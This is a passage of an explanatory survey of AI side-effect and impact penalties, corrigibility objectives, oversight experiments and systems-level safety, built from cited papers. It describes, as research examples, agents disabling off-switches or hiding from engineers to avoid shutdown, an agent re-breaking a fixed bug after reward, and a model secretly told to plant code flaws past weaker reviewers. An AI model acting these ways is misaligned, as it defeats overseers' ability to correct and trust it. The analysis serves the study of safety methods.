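A third method begins with a reason for disliking side effects, namely that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, therefore add a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks:

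r<sub>aux</sub>(s) = β D(s) Σ<sub>i</sub> F(i) V<sub>i</sub>(s).

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each future task gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches a particular goal state, so V<sub>i</sub>(s) is the average of γ<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of steps from s to that state. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

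This bonus alone would encourage the agent to take food from someone about to eat it, since a future task might involve the food. To prevent that, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state, and give the bonus only once both agents have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, V<sub>i</sub> becomes γ<sup>max(n, n′)</sup>, where n′ is the number of steps from the baseline. If the goal is out of reach from the baseline, the task earns no bonus whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to take the food. In deterministic worlds, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

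### Electricity and the state description

These methods count a change only if it affects something in the agent's model of the world. In the four-state room, a robot that uses a kilowatt-hour of electricity to compute its route ends in the same state as one that uses a thousandth as much. Reachability is the same in both cases, so the electricity adds nothing to the penalty, however large λ is.

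The designer could add electricity to the description. Suppose the room also has a backup battery that the robot can drain but not recharge. There are now eight states, all reachable while the vase is whole and the battery is full. Draining the battery leaves four reachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the vase also leaves four, and doing both leaves two, for a penalty of 0.75. The penalty now covers the battery, but only because somebody thought to include it, and draining the battery is penalised as much as breaking the vase. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, learned from human feedback. A price on electricity could also supply such a weight.

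Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) conceded a version of this problem when they scaled up attainable utility in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They write that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect. Learning the penalty also takes extra computing. Their agent needed 8 hours of graphics-processor time per trial, against 6 for the same learning method without the penalty, and the penalty didn't count the extra two hours as impact. Krakovna and colleagues also list higher energy use in training as a drawback of the future-task method.

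### Interfering with other people's changes

An agent penalised for every change in the world may try to prevent changes unrelated to its task. The 2018 tests used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi counts as a loss relative to the starting state, so agents that used the starting state as their baseline took the dish off the belt, whether they used relative reachability or attainable utility. Agents with either inaction baseline left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

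For the future-task method, Krakovna and colleagues proved that the imaginary second agent removes the incentive to interfere if the world involves no chance. Since max(n, n′) is at least n′, and γ is less than 1, γ<sup>max(n, n′)</sup> is never greater than γ<sup>n′</sup>, which is what the agent would earn on that task by following the baseline. The same holds for every task and time, so the agent can't increase its total bonus by departing from the baseline, and will depart only for the sake of the current task.

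Random events make it harder to compare an agent's action with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The agent shouldn't interfere with the visitor on those visits, but it shouldn't break the vase itself on the others. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing what the visitor was going to do on that visit. A simulator can replay the same random events with the agent idle, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. On a shared server, it would require knowing which edits other users would have made if the agent had never touched their files.

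### Undoing the task's own good effects

Using inaction from the start as the baseline has a different fault, called offsetting. In one example, a vase on the conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the agent has saved it and collected the reward, every step with the vase intact counts as a deviation. The agent then does best by putting the vase back on the belt. Agents with discounted relative reachability did this in the 2018 tests. A coding agent with the same objective might fix a bug, collect its reward when the tests pass and then restore the bug.

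Measuring from the latest step stops this offsetting, because the agent is penalised only once for saving the vase, and the intact vase then becomes part of the baseline. But some offsetting is desirable. In a later example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door on its way to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default. An agent that compares itself with inaction from the latest step has already been penalised for the breakage, so it gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing with inaction from the start gives it a reason to close the door, because in that baseline the door stayed shut.

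In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the baseline of inaction from the start. To handle the vase on the belt, they changed the task reward so that the agent receives it in every state where the vase is safe, not only for lifting the vase off. They argue that a designer who can't list every side effect should at least be able to say what the task is for.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found this reply inadequate. A reward large enough to protect the result may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that the result causes later. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. An agent that earns reward for as long as its result lasts also has a new incentive to avoid being shut down. They proposed using a causal graph of the task to separate its intended consequences, which the agent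 should leave in place, from changes the agent made along the way, which it may reverse. Like the reply they criticise, their proposal does not cover tasks without a definite goal state.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it lands, the fall has become part of the latest-step baseline. Inaction rollouts, which compare the predicted futures after the action and after a no-op with the agent idle in both, are meant to catch such cases. In the version of Krakovna and colleagues, the rollout value of state s for a goal x is

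RV<sub>x</sub>(s) = (1 − γ) Σ<sub>k ≥ 0</sub> γ<sup>k</sup> V<sub>x</sub>(s<sub>k</sub>),

where s<sub>k</sub> is the state after k idle steps and V<sub>x</sub>(s<sub>k</sub>) is how well the agent could then achieve x. The factor 1 − γ makes this a weighted average over all future steps. The penalty uses the difference between the two rollout values in place of a comparison of the two present states.

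Turner and colleagues show why this is necessary with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on. At γ = 0.9, disabling the switch now is worth 10 on that goal. Waiting is worth 9, because Q is calculated as though the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. If waiting is instead evaluated with a rollout in which the agent stays idle, the agent is shut down. Waiting is then worth 0, and the penalty rises to 10.

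Whether a rollout shows the harm from deleting the folder depends on its length. If each step is one day, a comparison nine steps ahead, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments, would miss the job's failure on the twentieth day. The weighted average has no cut-off. At γ = 0.95, about 36% of its weight falls on the twentieth day and later, so the failure would count substantially. Neither method can detect the failure unless the agent's model includes the job.

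Assuming that the agent will stay idle after an action can also give a poor forecast. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can't plan a jump if the simulation doesn't let it prepare for the landing, and suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. The problem is worse when the agent is driving a car, because a driver who does nothing will crash. The 2018 paper had already noted that if the baseline is a crash, the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to define a suitable default for each kind of task. For an agent halfway through moving a database, it might be to finish the current table and then stop.

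### Penalties on good effects

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which Turner and colleagues justify on safety grounds. Suppose doing nothing would lead to shutdown. An agent that hides from its engineers can still pursue its auxiliary goals, so it is more able to achieve them than if it were switched off. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise hiding. In the off-switch test, the version that counted only losses disabled the switch, while the full version with rollouts did not.

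Only the full version passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests. An ordinary learner passed two, and relative reachability passed three when it used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also have passed all five with their baseline and absolute differences. If so, those choices matter more than whether the designer measures reachable states or attainable goals. The full version also had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

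Penalising every change also discourages beneficial ones. Lindner and colleagues note that if an agent running a chemical plant found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. They also describe a penalty on the total mass of waste compared with an idle plant. If one process releases a lot of oxygen and another releases a little poison, the penalty is lower for the process that releases poison. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, may make the agent shut the plant down, but no value of λ makes it prefer the process that releases oxygen.

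Value functions that reflect what people care about would correct this, but the designer would then have to say which changes are good, and much of the appeal of impact penalties was that they avoided this. Lindner and colleagues also suggest having the agent ask a person when the penalty is large. This seems more practical for a coding agent, since the developer can tell useful changes from harmful ones, though it adds oversight work.

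### SafeLife

Exact versions of these methods don't scale. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a server has far too many states for that. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent using an approximate version still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the future-task bonus.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test worlds by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, was a harder test for impact measures. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread far. Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that impact measures needed more research before they would work in large, changing worlds.

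A year later Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility there with a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress the game's screen into one number, and the goal was to make that number large. The test measured damage to fragile green patterns against how they would have developed without the agent. The task reward did not depend on these patterns.

| Task | Damage, compared with the same learner without a penalty | Task reward |
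|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, one auxiliary goal unrelated to green cells protected them, and the agent often did its task better as well. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also happened to guide learning. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one. In the main comparison, they also trained and scored the agents on the same sets of worlds. With a cruder penalty on every changed cell, the agent protected the green patterns better in two of the tasks but earned less reward, and it usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. The results support the idea that general measures can reduce damage nobody listed, but they don't show how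 much damage would remain where the testers hadn't chosen one kind to count.

### Choosing the weight

Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how much the designer suspects that the reward is wrong. If λ is too high, the agent may avoid finishing its task. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve no auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals SCALE, so a task with a reward of 1 gives the agent only 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this total is negative, and the agent does better never to finish. In SafeLife, an agent with a large enough penalty weight stopped moving altogether.

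A designer could start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so that one reduction takes the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. In a chaotic world, where every action changes almost everything, there may be no good weight, because one that permits ordinary movement also permits disasters. They suggest that comparing the probabilities of outcomes might help, because small random differences would average out.

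The early experiments partly avoided this problem. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight that did best in each test on a hidden score that included side effects. A designer deploying an agent would not have that score. In 2020, they used a more realistic rule, choosing the highest weight at which the agent could still do its task. This rule works without a list of side effects, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how many will occur.

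### Setting the weight from observed harm

In May 2026 two researchers proposed adjusting the weight while the agent works. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also replace Q-values with scores from any source, such as a small language model reviewing a change to some code. At each step the agent considers several candidate actions, including a cautious fallback a<sub>0</sub>, such as deferring to a person. It takes the action with the highest value of

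U(s, a) − λ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> |q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − q<sub>i</sub>(s, a<sub>0</sub>)|,

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is and q<sub>i</sub> is the score from reviewer i. The system then learns how much harm h<sub>t</sub> the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

λ<sub>t+1</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> + η(h<sub>t</sub> − α).

The user chooses α, the average rate of harm they will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The weight therefore holds steady when one action in twenty does harm.

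This yields a guarantee. Let Λ be a weight so high that the agent always chooses the fallback, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. Above Λ no harm occurs and the weight falls, so it can never exceed Λ by more than one adjustment, provided it doesn't start higher. Adding up the updates over n actions gives

average harm = α + (λ<sub>n</sub> − λ<sub>0</sub>)/(ηn) ≤ α + ((Λ − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η + 1)/n.

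With the same α and η, a starting weight of 0 and Λ = 1, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has arranged.

In the main experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate solutions to each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, on average, the experimenters secretly told it to plant a flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough solution was the fallback. Ten weaker reviewers, each shown only a few of the project's other files, scored each candidate. The system accepted a flawed solution in 5.0% of cases when the target was 5%, and in 17.0% when the target was 20%. In text-based games that offer chances to behave unethically, the violation rate was 6.2% with a target of 5% and 10.9% with a target of 10%, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent.

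The method stayed close to its targets, but in the coding test the reviewers added little. Always taking the fallback solved 12.0% of the problems with no flaws, and always taking the thorough solution solved 29.0% with flaws in 55.0%. Picking the thorough solution at random 9% of the time, and the fallback otherwise, would have given the same 5% rate of flaws as Overman and Bayati's system and solved about 13.5% of the problems. Their system solved 14.3%, a difference of about two problems in 300. The feedback rule can hold harm to a target even with poor reviewers, but the system then does less useful work.

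The guarantee also depends on learning the harm right after each action. In the experiment, the system knew for certain whether it had just accepted a flaw. When this feedback is delayed by up to D actions, Overman and Bayati prove a similar bound with an extra term of D/n, where n is the number of actions taken. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and some harms take 30 days to appear, D is 30,000. The extra term then falls below one percentage point only after three million actions, or about eight years. This is a worst-case bound, but it gives only weak assurance about delayed harms.

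Side effects that nobody records don't enter the calculation. The proof assumes that at least one reviewer scores every action differently from the fallback. If no reviewer considers electricity, two actions that differ only in their power use receive the same penalty at any weight. Overman and Bayati say the method controls a long-run rate and is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes. For example, it would make little sense to tolerate a 5% rate of deleting a company's only database.

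### A penalty on changes in belief

An agent on a real server can't compare two complete states, because it sees only part of either. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, therefore compares the agent's beliefs. Corrigible here means that the agent remains open to correction and shutdown. Let b be the agent's probability distribution over states before it acts, and b′ its distribution afterwards. With k auxiliary goals u<sub>i</sub>, each scored from 0 to 1, the penalty is

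(1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> |E<sub>S∼b</sub>[u<sub>i</sub>(S)] − E<sub>S∼b′</sub>[u<sub>i</sub>(S)]|,

where E<sub>S∼b</sub> is the average over the states the agent considers possible. For example, suppose one goal is to have a working off-switch. If an action lowers the agent's confidence in the switch from 90% to 60% and leaves a second goal unchanged, the penalty is 0.3/2 = 0.15.

Nayebi ranks this penalty fourth of five objectives, below deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch and telling the truth, and above only the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for violating a higher objective. This removes the need to find one delicate value of λ, but it also removes the flexibility to accept some impact for the sake of the task. If one of the auxiliary goals were to keep eggs whole, the strict ranking would not let an agent break them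 to make an omelette.

For a single round in which the agent can act, shut down or wait for a person's decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy waits, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. The guarantee for many rounds requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the five weights, with the last multiplied by the largest possible task reward. One of these margins is at most the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of M because M also includes three larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, an effect two steps away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one.

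The bound on the probability of failure also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. For T rounds, one of its factors is (1 − γ<sup>−T</sup>)/(1 − γ<sup>−1</sup>), which is about 1.1 billion after ten rounds at γ = 0.1. The learned parts of the agent would have to be almost perfect for the bound to be useful, and Nayebi separately proves that no program can decide for every agent whether it will ever misbehave. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about deferred effects. It could in principle cover electricity, since Nayebi mentions preserving the power supply as a possible auxiliary goal, but the proofs hold for whatever goals the designer chooses, even if those goals leave electricity out.

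### Many agents, each with its own baseline

An agent may receive no penalty for its part in an overload even if its state description includes electricity. Suppose every agent's model records whether the power line with room for a thousand sessions is overloaded, and each agent compares the world with one in which it alone had stayed idle. If 900 sessions are running, no agent affects whether the line is overloaded, so none is penalised. With 1,001, any one agent's withdrawal would prevent the overload, so each receives the full penalty. With 1,002, the line would still be overloaded if one agent withdrew, so none is penalised.

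Comparing with a world in which all the agents were idle would reveal the overload. But the result would be nearly the same whatever any one agent did, so it would give none of them much reason to stop. The designer could instead record the load in kilowatts and penalise each session for what it adds. But a fixed penalty is the same on an empty line as on a full one, and a λ high enough to prevent an overload in the early evening would also hold back harmless work at night.

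## Treating safety as a property of the whole system

No single agent's action explains a harm like an overloaded power line, so some researchers conclude that the single action is the wrong thing to judge. In their view, safety depends on how the parts of a system work together, including the people who use a model, the software around it and the organisations that run it. Safety engineers reached this position long before AI agents existed, after studying accidents in which no part had failed.

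### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes one such accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer did this when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

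Better components would not have helped, because none had failed. Freezing the reactor's controls caused the harm, so the accident is also a warning about methods that treat halting as the safe choice, as Baheri and Wei's filter does.

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, separates safety from reliability. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability, which is how likely it is to do what its specification requires under given conditions. But whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Likewise, a command to delete a folder may be safe in one system and dangerous in another.

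People's decisions can go wrong in the same way. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot near Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The chart labelled the beacon R, so the pilot typed R into the flight computer. An evaluator who had only the chart would have approved this, but in the computer's database R meant a different beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations, ranging from the pilot's failure to check the new course to the lack of a world standard for navigation databases.

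Leveson also argues that the cause of an accident may build up over years. Before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, cost cutting had removed refrigeration, delayed maintenance and reduced the workforce. A worker then left out a safety disk while washing pipes, but Leveson thinks another small error would have set off an accident if this one hadn't. Each earlier decision may have looked reasonable to whoever made it, because its danger depended on decisions in other departments.

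Leveson proposes treating safety as a problem of control. Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and work out constraints that the whole system must respect. They then decide who or what will enforce each constraint, and what feedback will show that it isn't being met. On the shared server, one constraint might be that nobody may remove a folder that a scheduled job still needs. The job scheduler could enforce this by locking those folders, since it already has the list of jobs. The agent's deletion would then fail, and an error message could explain why.

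In that design, the check is still local, because the server refuses one command at one moment, but working out which constraint to enforce required a view of the whole system. Leveson is therefore closer to the defenders of step-level checks than it first appears. Their proof depends on a complete description of the server, and a systems analysis is a way to look for what is missing from that description.

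Several researchers have applied this approach to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) examines how well Leveson's method of hazard analysis suits AI systems, treating the model, its developers and its users together. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons from past disasters and call for organisations to keep requirements and responsibilities traceable. In the deleted-folder example, that would mean recording who must check for dependent jobs. But case studies of accidents can't show how often harm comes from interactions rather than from an ordinary fault or a plainly bad action.

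### Is safety a property of the model?

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about language models. They objected to the assumption that a developer can make a model safe before anyone knows how it will be used. One example is a phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening something harmful. The text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model does not need to see to write the email. A model that refused every such request would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails.

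Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, to be outside the model. They also think misuse is much easier to identify afterwards than to prevent request by request. An analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account, and may have evidence of an actual attack, while the model has to judge each request as it arrives.

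The essay is mainly about misuse, whether malicious or milder, such as students cheating on homework, and says its argument applies less strongly to accidents. It also allows exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce in any setting because it is harmful however it is used.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He considers blanket statements that exclude either unhelpful, because finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought.

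The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is still useful. Much of it disappears once we distinguish certifying that a system is safe from making it safer. Testing the model alone can't certify that an agent will do no harm on a particular server, but changing the model can still reduce the risk on thousands of servers at once. For example, a tendency to deceive users would be dangerous almost anywhere, and researchers could look for it without knowing where the model will run.

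The phishing example is also weaker for agents, because an agent can often open an attachment before sending it. An attacker could respond by having one agent write the message and another attach the file, so that neither sees both.

### Two harmless agents and a forbidden result

Cosimo Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a mathematical version of this problem. Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, represents a system as a set V of capabilities, such as reading a database or sending an email. A rule S → v means that anyone with all the capabilities in the set S can also obtain the capability v. If an agent starts with a set of capabilities A, its closure cl(A) contains A and everything the agent can reach by applying the rules again and again. Some capabilities are forbidden, and together they form the set F. A is safe when its closure contains nothing forbidden:

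cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

The smallest example has three capabilities. Let u<sub>1</sub> be reading the payroll, u<sub>2</sub> be sending messages outside the company and f be leaking the payroll to an outsider. Only f is forbidden, and there is one rule:

{u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>} → f.

| Who is acting | Capabilities at the start | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent | u<sub>1</sub> | u<sub>1</sub> | Yes |
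| Email agent | u<sub>2</sub> | u<sub>2</sub> | Yes |
| Both together | u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> | u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, f | No |

The payroll agent lacks u<sub>2</sub> and the email agent lacks u<sub>1</sub>, so the rule doesn't apply to either one, and neither can reach anything new alone. Together, they satisfy both conditions of the rule and can reach f. As the theorem states, two safe sets of capabilities can therefore combine into an unsafe one.

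The example needs a rule with at least two conditions. Suppose every rule had only one. Any capability the agents could reach together would then trace back, through a chain of rules, to a single capability that one of them had at the start. That agent could have reached it alone, so

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B),

and two safe agents would remain safe together. A diagram that only has arrows from one capability to another can't represent the payroll leak, unless someone adds an extra point that stands for having both capabilities.

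A second paper shows how general the result is. Datalog is a language for querying databases with rules that derive new facts from existing ones. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that the capability model is equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, which has no variables. Each capability becomes a fact and each rule becomes a Datalog rule. The translation works in both directions and preserves which sets are safe. The theorem then needs only the rule

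p<sub>1</sub> ∧ p<sub>2</sub> ⇒ q,

where ∧ means "and". The fact q follows from p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> together but from neither alone.

The facts need not be about agents. Let p<sub>1</sub> be that a folder has been deleted, p<sub>2</sub> that a monthly job reads it, and q that the job fails. Neither the deletion nor the job is harmful without the other.

Not every system with joint conditions has this problem, contrary to Spera's claim. A travel service may need both a flight price and a hotel price to offer a package, but if nothing forbidden follows from the package, the combination is safe. The exact condition follows from Spera's definitions. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one member would make it safe. Two safe sets can have an unsafe union exactly when some minimal unsafe set has at least two members. Splitting such a set into two nonempty parts gives two safe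 sets with an unsafe union. If every minimal unsafe set has only one member, any unsafe union contains one of those members, and the original set it came from was already unsafe.

The overloaded power line also meets this condition. Any 1,001 sessions running at once form a minimal unsafe set. Ending any one of them would make the rest safe, so checking any smaller group would reveal no problem.

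### What the theorem leaves open

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians already knew that joint conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can add up to a dangerous one. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to systems of AI agents.

The theorem also doesn't show that dangerous combinations are common. Spera examined 900 examples of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found joint conditions in 42.6% of them. But a joint condition is usually an ordinary feature of a task, like needing two prices to offer a package. Spera says the figure doesn't show that any safety incident occurred. It shows that the structure behind the theorem is common, but not how often that structure leads to harm.

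Checking a combined system is also fairly easy once the rules are known. Spera's algorithm keeps a count of the unmet conditions for each rule. Whenever the agents gain a capability, the algorithm lowers the count for every rule that needs it. When a count reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's result to the list of what the agents can reach. The number of steps grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the largest number of conditions in any rule. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four conditions each, that is about 21,000 steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

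Spera claims that it is computationally hard to decide whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set. This appears to be a mistake, because a set can be tested quickly from the definition by checking the full set and then checking it again with each member removed in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long, because there may be a huge number of them. For example, if a forbidden result needs one capability from each of 20 pairs, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, minimal unsafe sets. But checking one particular group of agents doesn't require that list.

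Finding the rules is a harder problem. If nobody has recorded that the monthly job reads the folder, the algorithm will classify the deletion as safe, no matter how much of the system it covers. Checking the whole system therefore depends on the same missing facts as checking a single action.

Spera concludes that component-level checks alone can never guarantee a system's safety, which is true if each check tests only whether an agent could reach the forbidden result by itself. A stricter check can be enough. Suppose none of the agents working inside the company can send messages outside it. No group of those agents can do so either, so they cannot leak the payroll under the rule in the example. An inspector can check this one agent at a time, although somebody had to consider the whole system to choose the restriction, and it also blocks useful emails. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is less restrictive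 because it requires approval for sending data only after an agent has read some.

The model also can't represent safeguards. In Spera's system, adding a capability can make a safe set of capabilities unsafe, but never the reverse. Designers often add a part to a real system to make the other parts safer, such as a monitor that blocks suspicious emails or an AI auditor that catches a tired person's mistakes.

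### What alignment benchmarks measure

If safety depends on the whole system, tests of a model may say little about what happens when people use it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a system in use as

B = f(M, S, C).

The model alone does not determine an AI agent's behavior unless the scaffolding and context are fixed or make no difference. The scaffolding includes the instructions, memory and tools around the model, and the context includes the agent's users, its task and the people who oversee it.

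The paper's example is a model that answers doctors' questions about drug interactions. One hospital passes each question straight to the model. Another has the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before recommending anything. The model is identical in both, but only the second system reveals that important information is missing. A test of the model alone would give both hospitals the same score.

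Vishwarupe and colleagues then examined what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. Two outside coders rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features of how people and models work together. None of the 16 measured whether a system helps its user check an answer, for example by citing evidence or pointing out what it is unsure of. Only one gave any credit for letting the user steer how the model works, and that credit was partial. A system can therefore score well on accuracy and still leave its users with a lot of checking to do.

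To see whether scaffolding makes a difference, they also collected 180 transcripts from three models under four sets of instructions. The set that explicitly told the model to help the user verify its answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on this feature from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot. With only 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, the exact scores are uncertain, but the contrast between the first two models is large.

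This result supports O'Keefe as well as Narayanan and Kapoor. The same model behaved differently with different instructions, so a test of the model alone would have missed their effect. The choice of model mattered too, because the same instructions had different effects on different models.

The audit shows that a model's score isn't enough to predict how a deployed system will behave, but the score may still be useful evidence. A model that does badly in many different tests is probably riskier in most deployments. The audit did not compare benchmark scores with harm in real deployments, so it doesn't show how well the scores predict harm. Its eight features also concern the people who use a system, so a deployment could receive full marks on all of them while its electricity use or mistakes harmed someone else.

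### Rushed patches

An AI system could affect organisations that do not use it. Suppose AI tools find thousands of security flaws in widely used software within a few weeks. Organisations hurry to install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws, and one rushed patch takes a hospital's booking system offline.

Finding a flaw and fixing it are both useful, and an evaluator who looked at either step alone would probably approve it, because the outage would come from how quickly the fixes had to go in. But leaving the flaws unpatched might lead to something worse than an outage, so a fair assessment of the whole system would also have to count the attacks that the patches prevented.

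### When the system is the physical world

Some critics extend the system's boundary much further, to include the energy, minerals and natural systems on which society depends. They argue that an AI system could refuse every harmful request and pursue only the goals people gave it, and still be unsafe if its widespread use depletes these resources. They complain that AI safety research takes them for granted. They make two causal claims, which run in opposite directions.

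Some critics claim that AI strains physical systems. Data centres use electricity, and their equipment contains copper and other minerals that are also needed to replace fossil fuels. Testing this claim requires comparing AI's total demand for these resources with the supply, and with what demand would have been without AI. The critics say that nobody has yet calculated the combined needs of AI and the move to cleaner energy. Until someone does, rising consumption shows that AI adds to the pressure, but not that it will exhaust anything society depends on. AI might also save resources elsewhere, and a whole-system assessment would have to include those savings.

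The other claim is that failing physical systems would make AI less safe. This could be true even if AI used no electricity. Safety methods generally assume reliable power, working institutions and people available to intervene. During a long energy crisis, for example, the old logs that Baheri and Wei's filter relies on might no longer match how the servers behave, and there might be nobody on duty to take over when the filter halts.

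That is a plausible way for a guarantee to fail, but it is hypothetical. Researchers could test the claim by taking a particular safety method, listing what it needs from the outside world and seeing how it performs when those things are missing. Evidence that AI uses a lot of power would not answer this question. The two claims need separate evidence even when they are connected, as when many data centres leave the grid at the same moment and disturb the supply that they and everyone else rely on.

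### Does every cost count as a safety problem?

One objection is that this stretches the word "safety" to cover every drawback of an action. Almost everything people do uses energy and materials. If that were enough to make an action unsafe, heating a hospital's wards would be unsafe. Asking whether an action is safe would then be much the same as asking whether it is worth doing, and evaluators would lose a useful way to single out actions that should not go ahead.

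Safety engineers use the word "safety" broadly. In the slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson defines it as the absence of losses, which include pollution, damage to a company's reputation and even a delayed product launch. But the same slides define an accident more narrowly, as an event that nobody wanted or planned. A blackout caused by too many agents would qualify, as would the failure of the monthly job. A data centre's ordinary electricity use would not, because its operators planned it.

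If the total load could cause a blackout, engineers can treat that load as a hazard and set a limit for the whole system. Routine electricity use below the limit may still impose an external cost, but calling that use unsafe doesn't help anyone decide how much of it to accept. That decision depends on how large the cost is, who bears it and what people gain in return.

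## Letting prices and liability carry the missing information

Economists have long proposed using prices to account for distant effects that people can't see. If the price of a resource includes the harm that using it does to others, a buyer who weighs the price against the benefit takes that harm into account. An AI agent could then judge an action from local information, because that information would include the price. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can work similarly, since someone who expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it.

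### What a price can convey

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because knowledge of particular circumstances is scattered among millions of people. The person on the spot knows the local facts but little about the rest of the economy, and needs some way to make decisions that fit with the rest.

In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, the price rises and people who use tin start to economise. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer too, and the adjustment spreads. Most of these people never learn why tin became scarcer. They only need to know how much harder it has become to get compared with the other things they use.

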